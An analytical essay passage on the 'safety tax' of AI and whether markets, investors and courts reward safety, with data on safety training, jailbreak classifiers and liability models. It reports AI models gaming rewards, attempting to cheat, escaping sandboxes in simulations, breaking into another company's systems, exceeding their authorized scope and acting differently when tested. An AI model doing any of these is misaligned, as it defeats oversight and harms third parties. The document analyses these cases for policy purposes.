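When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT to follow instructions, its scores fell below GPT-3's on tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and translation from French. They called this loss an alignment tax and recovered most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training. The final model beat GPT-3 at sentence completion but still trailed it on reading comprehension and translation.

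People still liked InstructGPT much better than GPT-3. The contractors preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. For most users, then, the training made the model more useful. But it mainly taught the model to do what the user asked, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that the model usually complied even when the request could lead to harm. Their result is therefore little evidence of how much usefulness a model loses when it is trained to refuse requests.

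Tiansheng Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested that more directly in *Safety Tax*, using reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They trained an open model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, used a short fixed thought followed by a refusal, while the other, SafeChain, used long chains of reasoning. They then measured accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

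| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before it was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only seven points, but removed only about half of the harmful answers. Training with either method took 15 minutes or less on eight processors, so the main drawback was the lost accuracy rather than the time or computing.

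These figures probably exaggerate what a large developer would lose. The researchers did all the safety training at the end, used a small and narrow set of examples, and did nothing to maintain the model's reasoning ability. The effect also varied between models. DeepSeek32B lost only one point on a science test after SafeChain training, though its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO32B lost eight points and became no safer.

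Other researchers have since tried to reduce the loss. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the model writes its own safety examples instead of learning from another model's, and the paper reports a favorable balance of safety and reasoning on two families of open models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) selects examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for answers that a program can check. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) starts earlier, adding synthetic texts to the data used in pretraining, the first stage of training, and reports only a marginal effect on general ability.

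*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that earlier remedies reduce the performance lost to safety training but leave a slight loss. Newer methods may do better, but the evidence comes mostly from their inventors' own tests on open models. We can be fairly confident that crude safety training substantially reduces performance and that better methods make the loss much smaller. Only the developer of a frontier model could measure whether any loss remains in it.

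### What filters cost

A developer can put a filter around a model instead of changing the model itself. Anthropic uses separate programs, called classifiers, to look for dangerous requests and answers, especially about chemical and biological weapons. In Anthropic's tests, the first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to trick the model into helping) from 86% to 4.4%. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this protection raised computing costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse another 0.38% of harmless queries.

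The next generation of filters needed much less computing. A very simple program reads the model's internal activity as it works and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Reading this activity takes almost no extra computing because the model has already produced it. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds about 1% to computing. In a month of real use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. It was also harder to trick, and 1,700 hours of attempts produced no jailbreak that worked across many questions. If running a model costs $100 million a year, the old filters would have added almost $24 million and the new ones would add about $1 million.

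An intermediate version of the new system, which examined questions and answers together, cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but needed 50% more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the conference paper on the system, reports that the final design needs 40 times less computing than the researchers' basic version of that classifier. Anthropic could have stopped at the intermediate version and concluded that safety requires a great deal of computing, so the amount a safeguard needs one year can be a poor guide to what will be needed the next.

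Average refusal rates also hide how unevenly wrongful refusals affect users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first generation, reports that the filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test but 26% of those in a test for specialists. Suppose one harmless query in a thousand is advanced chemistry, and the filter blocks 26% of those and nothing else. The overall rate of wrongful refusals would be only 0.026%, but a chemist would find the product close to useless. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes in the paper's tests.

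*BioFirewall* (August 2026), an outside test of three Claude models, found large differences in how they handled biological sequences, some for toxins and some harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%. Sonnet also refused slightly more of the toxins, 83% against 76%, but that difference could be due to chance. A biologist using Sonnet would therefore have far more harmless work refused, with little clear gain in safety. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the harmless sequences on grounds of danger, but it also accepted all the toxins.

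### Safety work that pays for itself

Some faults harm both customers and outsiders. An agent asked to tidy one folder might delete the customer's backups in another, or enter another company's network. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, had this kind of fault. If the developer would have fixed such a fault even if it could never hurt an outsider, the repair is ordinary product work and adds nothing to the safety tax.

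Cheating in training is a similar case. A model that learns to earn its reward without doing the task may later give a programmer false reports that the software works. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible, to test whether the same habit also makes a model dangerous. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The company's public models did not behave as badly in the same tests. Fixing environments that allow cheating should therefore give customers more honest work and protect other people.

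Customers and outsiders don't always want the same thing. An agent that uses somebody else's password may finish the job sooner, and its owner may never ask how. A customer who wants help with a weapon will be dissatisfied when the model refuses. In these cases, the developer pays for safeguards that benefit other people.

Early tests can also save a developer from repeating work. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was gaming its rewards in training, for instance by adding excessive disclaimers to earn credit for honesty. The company went back to an earlier copy of the model and lost three days of training. With the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, it detected similar cheating only late in training, when starting again would have meant repeating much more work.

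Suppose a check takes *c* days, the chance of a fault is *p*, and the developer loses *e* days if it finds the fault early and *l* days if it finds it late. The check saves time on average if

*c* < *p*(*l* − *e*).

If a model has a 20% chance of a fault, and finding the fault early means losing three days instead of 30, a check saves 5.4 days on average and takes one. A company that would have sold the model without ever repairing the fault saves no time by finding it early.

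### Safety research by AI

AI can reduce the staff time that safety research needs. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude did this research largely by itself. Claude read the literature, proposed a method, used it to train a model, tested the result and tried again. It worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, and closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect score.

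In the most practical trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its normal alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best needed only about 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. If this result holds in regular use, a job that once took OpenAI months could take days.

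Anthropic reports no loss of capability from the methods Claude found, partly because it rejected any method that lowered the model's scores on a chosen set of abilities. It acknowledges that other abilities may have suffered unnoticed, and that it did not test whether the improvements survive a long period of further training. The 28 human safety researchers it compared with Claude did worse, but they had at most eight hours each and couldn't test and revise their ideas as Claude could.

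The automated researchers also needed supervision. Another model read about 1,600 records of their work and found attempts to cheat in 39. Catching such attempts will become harder if future models' written reasoning no longer shows their plans to cheat.

Faster safety research may not lead to earlier releases, because developers use the same AI to speed up everything else. In the six-week product example, if AI halves the time every task takes, one fault delays the release by half a week instead of a week. If AI halves only the time spent on product work, the delay grows to four weeks.

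### Fast and stable software teams

Software engineers have argued about speed and safety for much longer than AI developers have, and they have more data. DORA, a research program now at Google, surveys people who build software. It measures speed by how often a team releases changes, how long a change takes to reach users, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed release. It measures instability by how many releases need an urgent repair and how many are unplanned responses to an incident. In its history of these measures, DORA reports that it had found by 2015 that the best teams were both faster and more stable. Harvey writes in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics* that "speed and stability are not tradeoffs" and that the two go together for most teams.

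This sounds like good evidence for Jensen Huang's "false choice" claim, and it has a plausible explanation. Small changes are easier to check and undo, so a team that releases them, as Harvey advises, can release more often and break less.

But a correlation between teams doesn't show what happens when one team hurries. A strong team with excellent automatic tests might release ten changes a week with 2% failing if it runs all its checks, or 14 with 4% failing if it skips some. A weak team without such tests might release two a week with 10% failing, or three with 15% failing if it skips checks. Whatever each team decides, the faster team will look more stable in a survey, even though both teams have to choose between speed and stability every week.

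DORA's own figures on AI point to such a trade-off. Its 2025 report compares people with the same traits, environment and processes, and estimates that those who use more AI have higher throughput and higher instability, according to a passage quoted by the software analyst firm RedMonk. Google Cloud summarizes the survey of nearly 5,000 people in the same way. Because these are survey answers, we can't be sure that AI caused the instability, but the comparison comes closer to showing what happens when a given team speeds up.

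*Balancing AI tensions*, by Baolin and Harvey, offers an explanation based on 1,110 comments by Google engineers. AI helps people write code faster, but they then spend much of the saved time checking it, and their colleagues have more code to review. In 2025 DORA stopped sorting teams into four levels from low to elite. RedMonk (2025) reports that DORA now describes seven types of team, using eight measures that include burnout and friction as well as speed and stability.

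The survey can still support a weaker version of Huang's claim. A developer that invests for years in good tests and containment may become both faster and safer, like the strong team in the example. But this long-term gain doesn't help the developer decide whether to spend another three weeks on a model due next Monday.

Failures of AI models can also be harder to undo than failures of ordinary software. Most failures that DORA counts happen in a team's own service, where the team notices them and can restore the old version. An AI developer can't undo a break-in at another company or recall published weights. It also can't divide the training of a frontier model into changes as small as those Harvey recommends, although it can release the finished model to a few users at a time.

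## Whether customers, investors and courts reward safety

Huang sees no need for new laws because he expects the market to punish developers for unsafe products. Markets do this well when the harm falls on customers, but less well when it falls on other people. A bar's customers will soon stop coming if it gives them food poisoning, but they may keep coming for years if its noise keeps the family upstairs awake.

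### Three tests for a market reward

A market rewards a seller for safety when the buyer bears the harm, can tell before buying which product is safer, and can switch to that product. If one of these conditions fails, the reward shrinks or disappears. How well AI products meet these conditions varies greatly with the type of harm.

| Harm | Does the buyer bear it? | Can the buyer see the difference first? | Can the buyer switch? |
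|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in a company's workflow | Mostly | Yes, except for rare errors | Yes, at some cost |
| Leaked customer data | In part | Hardly | Yes, but the data stays leaked |
| Harm to a vulnerable user | Yes, if the user is the buyer | Hardly | Yes, but habit and stored conversations make it harder |
| Attack on a third party | No | Hardly, and has little reason to look | Yes, but has little reason to |

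An accounting firm that wants a model to read invoices can run 500 old invoices through two models and count the mistakes. The firm itself pays for mistakes, in overtime and lost clients, and it can send next month's invoices to whichever model did better. Developers therefore have a strong reason to make their models accurate. The trial would still miss many rare errors. If a model misreads one invoice in 1,000, there is about a 61% chance that the firm will see no mistakes in 500 (0.999⁵⁰⁰).

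A clinic that uses an AI assistant for its letters bears only part of the harm if the developer leaks its patients' records. The patients bear the rest, though their losses also cost the clinic some money, since some will leave and others may claim compensation. The clinic can ask about the developer's security before signing a contract, but it can't easily check the answers.

A person in distress who confides in a chatbot may be directly harmed by it without recognizing the harm. In November 2024 Google's Gemini told a student to die, one of thousands of incidents that *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared with companies' financial filings. Such an answer is obviously bad, but harm is much harder to notice when a chatbot agrees with everything a lonely user believes, and that user may well prefer it to a more careful chatbot.

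Customers lose nothing when a developer's agents break into somebody else's computers. Hugging Face didn't have to be an OpenAI customer for OpenAI's agents to break into its computers in July 2026, and it couldn't have protected itself by switching to Anthropic. Customers could still leave OpenAI in disgust or because they feared being next, but otherwise they have no reason to pay for other people's safety.

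### How careless sellers undercut careful ones

Even when buyers bear all the harm, they reward safety only if they can recognize it. Suppose two developers sell similar assistants, and a serious failure costs a customer $1,000. Each month, a failure happens to 1% of the careless developer's customers and 0.2% of the careful developer's, so the average customer loses $10 a month with the careless developer and $2 with the careful one. The careful developer spends an extra $2 per customer each month to achieve the lower failure rate.

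If customers could see the difference, they would pay up to $8 more for the careful product. The careful developer could charge $5 more, and both sides would be $3 better off. If customers can't see the difference, they won't pay extra, and the careless developer can win them by charging $1 less. They save $1 but give up a benefit worth $8 to them. Economists call this a market for lemons, after bad used cars that buyers can't tell from good ones.

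Experience corrects some of this, but slowly. After a year with the careless product, about 89% of individual customers will have had no serious failure (0.99¹²) and will honestly recommend it to their friends. A company with 1,000 employees using the same product would see about ten failures a month, compared with two from the careful developer, and could work out within a few months that it had chosen badly. Neither kind of customer can learn from experience about a disaster that has never happened before. We should therefore expect the market to reward safety most when large companies do the buying and failures are frequent.

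Competition can even make hidden faults worse if customers like the feature that causes them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes a case in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests hardly changed. Customers quickly notice a friendly tone but may never find out that the medical advice has got worse.

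The developer may not know how safe its product is either. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a company which overestimates its product's safety will invest too little in safety, even if its customers would pay for more.

### What outside audits can repair

An outside auditor can help buyers see differences they couldn't find on their own. There is some evidence that such publicity works. Allmendinger and colleagues cite one earlier study in which AI companies reduced the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public. In another, injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial reports. The mine result is more striking because regulators already had the records, and the new rule mainly put them in front of investors.

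But an auditor of a frontier model can report only what the available tests find. According to Bengio and colleagues, models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them and behave differently in real use. Testers also miss faults when they have too little time or access, so a clean result doesn't mean the risk is low. In older safety-critical industries, a product often has to meet a numerical standard of reliability. Computer scientists can't yet guarantee that an AI model meets such a standard, so two honest auditors could examine the same model and reach different verdicts.

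If the developer chooses and pays the auditor and can keep the report private, a strict auditor may get less work than a lenient one. These terms are worth checking for the outside auditors that the White House Accord of September 2026 provides for.

Even a perfect audit would not make customers care about harm that falls on other people. Suppose an auditor could prove that one company's agents never break into other people's systems and that a second company's agents sometimes do. The proof would be very useful to a court, a regulator or an insurer, but a customer who only wants a job done by Friday might still buy the second company's product.

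### Zuckerberg's case for the market

Mark Zuckerberg gave the most detailed version of the argument that the market rewards safety in a post on X on 15 September 2026. His main premise was that "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*), and he concluded that laboratories have a strong natural incentive to improve alignment. Asianet Newsable's *Zuckerberg counters call to slow AI, says labs have incentive for safety* quotes more of the post, in which he wrote that trust and alignment were becoming the most important capabilities for distinguishing models and that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". He added that laboratories face significant liability if their models cause harm.

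Zuckerberg's evidence was Meta's several-month delay of its AI agent Muse, which didn't depend on competitors doing the same. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he also supported independent evaluators and wanted more of them, of more kinds. That fits his argument, since alignment can set a product apart only if customers can find out which products have it.

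Zuckerberg's argument is strong for an agent that ignores its instructions. If you ask an agent to book a flight to Porto and it books Porto Alegre, you suffer, notice the mistake and try another agent next time. But his premise is about agents misaligned "with them", the people who use them. An agent that does exactly what its user wants can be very dangerous to everyone else, and a criminal would pay extra for such an agent. So his prediction could come true while AI became no safer, or even less safe, for outsiders.

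His prediction covers faults that harm both customers and outsiders, such as an agent exceeding its authorized scope. The market gives developers much less reason to fix faults that harm only outsiders.

Meta's delay shows that a large company with strong competitors can choose to wait several months. But we have only Meta's account of its reasons. Muse acts on behalf of its users, who would be among the first to suffer from its mistakes, so a company could delay such a product purely to protect its sales. A better test of Zuckerberg's view would be a developer that gave up months of revenue over a danger its own customers would never have noticed.

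### The limits of market, liability and regulatory incentives

Askell and colleagues wrote their paper in 2019, when all three worked at OpenAI. They accept the basic argument that Huang and Zuckerberg now make, that a company will invest the right amount in safety without being told to if markets work well and everyone knows exactly how dangerous each product is. In practice, they say, companies need pressure from customers, liability law, and regulation by government or the industry itself. They thought these pressures were all probably weaker for AI than for other products.

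Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model, just as airline passengers can't judge the software that flies the plane. Much of the harm falls on people who didn't buy the product, and some may fall on future generations, who can't sue. Liability law can't make a company pay more than it owns, and it has trouble with damage that many companies cause together, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online.

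Cars are a mixed case, because a fault can harm both the customer and other people. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a brake fault that could have injured people inside the car, pedestrians and other drivers. Drivers want good brakes for their own safety, which gives pedestrians some protection too. But drivers don't pay for the benefit to pedestrians, so the manufacturer still has too little reason to invest in brakes. Facial recognition is a harder case, because the buyer may want to misuse the system. Microsoft asked for regulation of this technology, which would also have made its competitors pay for safeguards.

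The paper also explains why companies in some industries compete hard and still make safe products. Drug companies, for example, gain a great deal from being first to sell a new medicine, but they don't generally skip the trials. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers have together made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. Huang's comparison with ordinary product markets therefore supports his view less than it seems to, because many of those markets already have the rules that he thinks AI doesn't need.

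The paper assumes that companies care only about profit in order to examine a bad case. It calls this assumption unrealistic, since employees and managers often care about the effects of their work, and it doesn't conclude that developers will be reckless. It also doesn't conclude that just any regulation would be adequate. It warns that regulators may understand the technology poorly, that companies can move abroad, and that a bad rule can increase risk.

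Seven years later, Bengio and colleagues described much the same problem under the heading of market failures. Companies have less reason to prevent a harm if it is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace to its source. For example, when someone uses an AI system to make fake intimate images of a woman, she suffers psychological and social harm that doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. Bengio and colleagues say only that companies "may" invest too little in prevention as a result, and they make no policy recommendations.

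The attack on Hugging Face was an easier case for the market than this description suggests, because it had one main victim, which soon knew whom it could ask for compensation. When a town's residents slowly stop believing their local newspaper, there is no obvious party they can ask for compensation.

### What customers pay for

The best evidence on individual customers comes from a survey of 1,999 American users in June 2026, reported in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026). Zou, who works at the company Profound, showed each user six pairs of imaginary subscriptions that differed in price and in how the provider treated conversations. Users chose one subscription from each pair or neither, and Zou used these choices to calculate how much each feature was worth to them.

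| Feature of the subscription | Stated value per month |
|---|---|
| No people reading the conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| No training of models on the conversations | $2.97 |

For very sensitive tasks, the value of keeping human readers out rose to $15.24. So people say they will pay for protection against a harm they would suffer themselves. None of the features concerned harm to anyone else or how dangerous the model was, so the experiment didn't measure what people would pay for safety in those senses. People may also pay less in practice than their stated choices suggest.

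The experiment printed privacy information next to the price, which users don't normally see. In the same survey, more than 80% of users said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but roughly 60% didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained models on those conversations, and only 18% had ever paid for a subscription with better privacy. Users who knew the answer had taken more steps to protect themselves, and this knowledge was a better predictor than an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. The lemons example would lead us to expect roughly this result. With privacy, the buyer bears the harm and the company often publishes its policy, but a developer's care in testing for dangerous abilities is much harder to look up.

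Trust seems to affect whether people pay for AI more than how much they pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about handing everyday tasks to AI agents, found that the odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee rose by about half with each step up the scale of trust in AI. Among those who would pay, trust had no clear connection with the amount. This was trust in AI generally, which Zou found to be about equally common among the users of each leading assistant (35 to 37%). If a scandal at one developer makes people distrust AI as a whole, its competitors lose customers too, and that developer bears only part of the loss.

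In the same survey, people said they would pay least for AI help with mental health and emotional support, a median of $2 a month, compared with $8.99 for help at work. Many people who want emotional support are likely to be vulnerable. If these answers reflect real spending, a developer loses little money when such users leave, so it has a stronger commercial reason to fix spreadsheet errors than to prevent harmful conversations.

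Anthropic looks like the best example of a developer that earns money by being trusted. In Zou's survey, 59% of people who ranked both Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and ChatGPT trusted Claude more. Among those who ranked both Claude and Google's Gemini, 66% trusted Claude more. About 34% of Claude's users had a paid subscription, either their own or through an employer or school, which was slightly more than for ChatGPT and almost twice the share for Gemini. If Anthropic's revenue grows faster than its competitors', it would be natural to conclude that safety helps sell AI products.

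However, people use Claude largely for programming. It was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks but for only 7% of users overall, compared with 58% for ChatGPT. A reputation for safety ought to help at least as much when people want personal advice or company, since they reveal more about themselves then, but Claude was significantly weaker in companionship than in coding. Its reputation also does little to attract new users. Among people who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41% put it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 54% for ChatGPT and 60% for Gemini. Among Claude's own users, 76% put it in their top three.

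Probably, many people choose Claude because it is good at their work and come to trust it later, or the people who try it already trusted it. Zou's survey can't distinguish between these explanations, or between safety and reliability, since a programmer may trust Claude because its code runs. Revenue figures would have the same problem. Isolating the effect of safety would require watching customers choose between products that cost the same and were equally good at coding, but only one of which was known to be safer for outsiders.

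Zou's survey took place a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it doesn't show how customers reacted. OpenAI's sales afterwards would be hard to interpret, because a company in a fast-growing market can lose a tenth of its expected customers over a scandal and still report record growth. Users' complaints about the rollout of GPT-6 Astra in September are more direct evidence. Those users wanted the model sooner, as we would expect if customers thought the attack didn't concern them. But satisfied users and those who had already left had little reason to complain.

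Companies that buy AI also have reason to be careful because a failure can embarrass them in public. According to the National Law Review, 38% of S&P 500 companies now mention reputational risk from AI in their filings, more than mention any other AI risk. A bank whose chatbot insults its customers will look for another supplier, which helps protect those customers. The bank has much less reason to worry about what the supplier's agents do elsewhere, unless a scandal becomes so large that buying from the supplier is embarrassing.

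### What investors notice

Investors who are never harmed by an AI system still have a reason to care about its safety, because the developer might have to pay for the harm it causes. Publicly traded American companies must tell investors about any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important, so their filings show which AI harms they expect might cost them money.

Allmendinger and colleagues compared the warnings in companies' filings with reported AI incidents. They collected 9,001 incidents reported from 2016 to September 2026 and identified the companies that had provided or used each system. For 1,901 of these, they could examine a company's filings from both before and after the incident. They sorted incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk, mostly using AI models, and people checked samples of the models' work. They then looked for each incident's type of risk in the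 filings.

For half of the incidents, the companies had not mentioned the type of risk in earlier filings and did not mention it in the next one. Companies disclosed the type of risk in 67% of cases where a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but in 2% of cases of harm to public information, democracy or the balance of power. One case in the latter group was a change to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%. The share of undisclosed incidents was 41% when the victims were individuals or organizations and 78% when the victim was society as a whole.

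Companies have become more forthcoming about some harms. They did not disclose 68% of incidents in 2022, but only 26% in the first half of 2026. The undisclosed share fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since then for discrimination and offensive content, but only from 99% to 96% for harms to society. This pattern fits better with the idea that companies disclose a harm once somebody can penalize them for it than with the idea that they were slow to learn about AI. If slow learning were the reason, we would expect all of these figures to improve together.

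Fraud cases support the same explanation. Companies failed to disclose the type of risk in 42% of fraud and manipulation cases, which include deepfake advertisements on Facebook that trick people out of their savings. The loss falls on the victims, and US law largely protects platforms from liability for what others post. Tesla had already warned investors about the type of risk in 93% of its incidents, compared with 41% at Meta. When driver assistance fails, Tesla's own customer may be in the car, and a crash is easy to trace.

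The study measures what companies disclose rather than what incidents cost them. Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that a harm may be missing from the disclosures because it cost nothing or because the company failed to report the cost. For a company as large as Alphabet, even an expensive mistake may be too small to interest investors. The study also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't publicly traded, although OpenAI was connected with more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Both would have to make such disclosures if they sold shares to the public.

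Share prices could show the cost more directly. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jiang and others, which found that prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. So investors do respond to AI failures, at least sometimes. They may react less to a disclosed risk because they had already allowed for it when they bought the shares. The fall in price reflects the total that shareholders expect to lose from repairs, departing customers and lawsuits, so it leaves out any harm to other people that nobody expects the company to pay for.

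Warning investors may also change little inside the company. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, but companies rarely revised their warnings to mention an incident after it happened. Only 1.7% of the incidents appeared in the filings of the companies responsible.

American securities law punishes companies that hide trouble from investors. In 2018 the company formerly known as Yahoo agreed to pay $35 million for failing to disclose a massive data breach, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million for misleading investors about the misuse of user data. These penalties give a company good reason to be honest with shareholders about a danger but less reason to remove it, since it can comply by describing the danger accurately.

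### When courts make developers pay

Courts can make a developer pay for harm to a stranger, which customers and investors can't do. Huang and Zuckerberg both rely on this. The US Treasury Secretary said that AI firms had asked for protection from liability, which suggests that Huang and Zuckerberg are partly right, because a company that expected never to lose a case wouldn't need that protection.

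The amount a developer expects to pay for harm depends on how likely victims are to win compensation. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and does $10 million of damage. If the hospital has a 50% chance of tracing the attack to the developer and then a 40% chance of recovering its full loss in court, the developer's expected liability is $2 million (0.5 × 0.4 × $10 million). The other $8 million is external harm. A developer that considered only its own costs would spend no more than $2 million to prevent the attack.

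It is uncertain whether courts will hold AI developers liable for harm. Bengio and colleagues note that victims can already sue under ordinary law, but that it is hard to connect a harm to a particular decision about a model's design, especially when developers keep information about their risk management private. Several companies may also share responsibility. If one company trains a model, a second builds a medical app on it and a clinic uses the app to answer patients, each can blame the other two. When AI agents act with little supervision, it is even harder to determine whose mistake caused the harm.

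When legal pressure does reach a company, it can be effective. Allmendinger and colleagues give the example of Facebook's face recognition system, which Meta shut down eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement in Illinois. Cruise, which ran self-driving taxis, recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. The researchers attribute changes like these to regulators, courts or the press, not to the companies' disclosures to investors. But both cases were favorable for the victims, because Facebook's users could show whose software had scanned their faces and everyone could see whose car had been in the accident.

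Fines can fill part of the gap, because a regulator can impose them without finding a victim who is able to sue. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices. Such a fine could turn a harm to society into a cost that investors notice. Existing law, which Huang prefers to rely on, may provide no penalty for harms that no individual can take to court.

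Neither damages nor fines work well for the largest disasters. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, and its owners lose the same amount whether the damage is $1 trillion or $10 trillion. For this reason, Askell and colleagues expect companies to give too little weight to extreme risks.

Insurance could make a developer pay for a risk before any harm occurs, through a premium that rises every year it neglects its safeguards. But insurers, like customers, have difficulty telling careful developers from careless ones, and an insurer that charges both the same premium doesn't reward care. It might instead exclude AI damage from the policy. The developer then bears more of the risk itself, which gives it a reason to avoid losses up to the amount that would bankrupt it, but victims are not compensated for losses beyond that amount.

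## How long to test before release, with and without a rival

A developer that expects to pay for some of the harm it causes must still decide how long to test. Another month of tests may uncover a fault, but meanwhile the model earns nothing and a competitor may sign up its customers. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) reduces this decision to two periods and a few quantities. Nobody can measure most of these quantities for a real model, so a company can't use the analysis to choose a release date. But the paper gives exact conditions under which two companies will both skip tests that both would prefer to run, and other conditions under which competition makes them wait too long.

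### One developer without a rival

Suppose a company has finished a model that has a probability *λ* of being unsafe. A safe model earns a profit of 1 in each period it is on sale, so all other amounts are multiples of one period's profit. It also gives customers a benefit of *C* beyond what they pay. An unsafe model causes a disaster in its first period on sale, after which the company withdraws it and the harm stops. The total harm is *D*, and the company's liability is *L*.

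The company can release the model now, test it during the first period and then decide whether to release it, or never release it. The test never fails a safe model, and it catches an unsafe one with probability *β*. The second period counts *δ* times as much as the first.

If the company releases now, it earns profit in both periods if the model is safe and pays *L* if it isn't:

release now = (1 − *λ*)(1 + *δ*) − *λL*.

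If it tests first, it gives up the first period's profit, but it pays for a disaster only if the model is unsafe and the test misses the fault:

test first = *δ*[(1 − *λ*) − *λ*(1 − *β*)*L*].

Never releasing is worth zero. The company compares these amounts, and setting the first two equal shows that it will release at once if the risk *λ* is below

1 / (1 + [1 − *δ*(1 − *β*)]*L*).

Setting the second amount to zero gives the risk above which the company won't release the model even if it passes the test:

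1 / (1 + (1 − *β*)*L*).

This second formula applies only if the test is good enough to be worth running, meaning *β* is greater than *δ*/(1 + *δ*).

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that both periods count equally (*δ* = 1), the test catches 80% of unsafe models, and *L* = 4, *C* = 1 and *D* = 20. The developer then releases at once if the risk is below 0.24 and tests first if it is between 0.24 and 0.56. To find what would be best for society, we replace the profit of 1 with the whole benefit, 1 + *C* = 2, and the liability, *L* = 4, with the whole harm, *D* = 20. The two thresholds fall to 0.11 and 0.33.

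| Risk that the model is unsafe | What the developer does | What is best for society |
|---|---|---|
| Below 11% | Releases at once | Release at once |
| 11 to 24% | Releases at once | Test first |
| 24 to 33% | Tests first | Test first |
| 33 to 56% | Tests first | Never release |
| Above 56% | Never releases | Never release |

If the risk is 20%, the developer expects to earn 0.8 by releasing now and 0.64 by testing first, so it skips the test. Society would lose 0.8 if the developer released now and gain 0.8 if it tested first.

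If the risk that the model is unsafe is 40%, the developer runs the test. If the model passes, the risk falls to about 12%. The developer will release a tested model if the remaining risk is below 20%, but society would accept no more than 9%, so they could disagree about whether to release the model even if they agree about the test result.

A developer that invests in better tests may release later, because the tests become worth waiting for. If the risk is 30%, the developer tests first when the test catches 80% of unsafe models, but releases at once when it catches only 40%, because a model that passed would still be too risky to justify the wait. When *δ* = 1, the developer ignores any test that catches fewer than half of unsafe models.

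### The liability that closes the gap

The developer weighs a liability of *L* against a profit of 1, while society weighs a harm of *D* against a benefit of 1 + *C*. The thresholds depend only on these ratios, so the developer will make the same choices as society would if

*L* = *D* / (1 + *C*).

In the example, this liability is 20/2 = 10. Putting 10 into the developer's two formulas gives thresholds of 0.11 and 0.33, the same as society's.

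The developer should pay for only half of the harm because it collects only half of the benefit. If it had to pay all 20, it would never release a model with a risk above 20%, although society would gain from testing models with a risk between 20% and 33% and releasing those that pass.

The formula can also give a liability lower than the present one. If customers gained nine times as much as the developer (*C* = 9), the right liability would be only 2, and a developer that expected to pay 4 would be too cautious. Anyone who expects AI to benefit its users by far more than they pay therefore has a reason to want lower liability for a given amount of harm. But a very large *D* raises the liability. If the harm were 2,000 and *C* were 1, the liability would be 1,000 periods' worth of profit, and the company would go bankrupt before it had paid.

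In the earlier hospital example, the developer expected to pay one fifth of the harm, as it does here (4 out of 20). With *C* = 1, victims' chance of recovering their losses would have to rise from 20% to 50% for the developer to have the right incentive to test.

### What a rival changes

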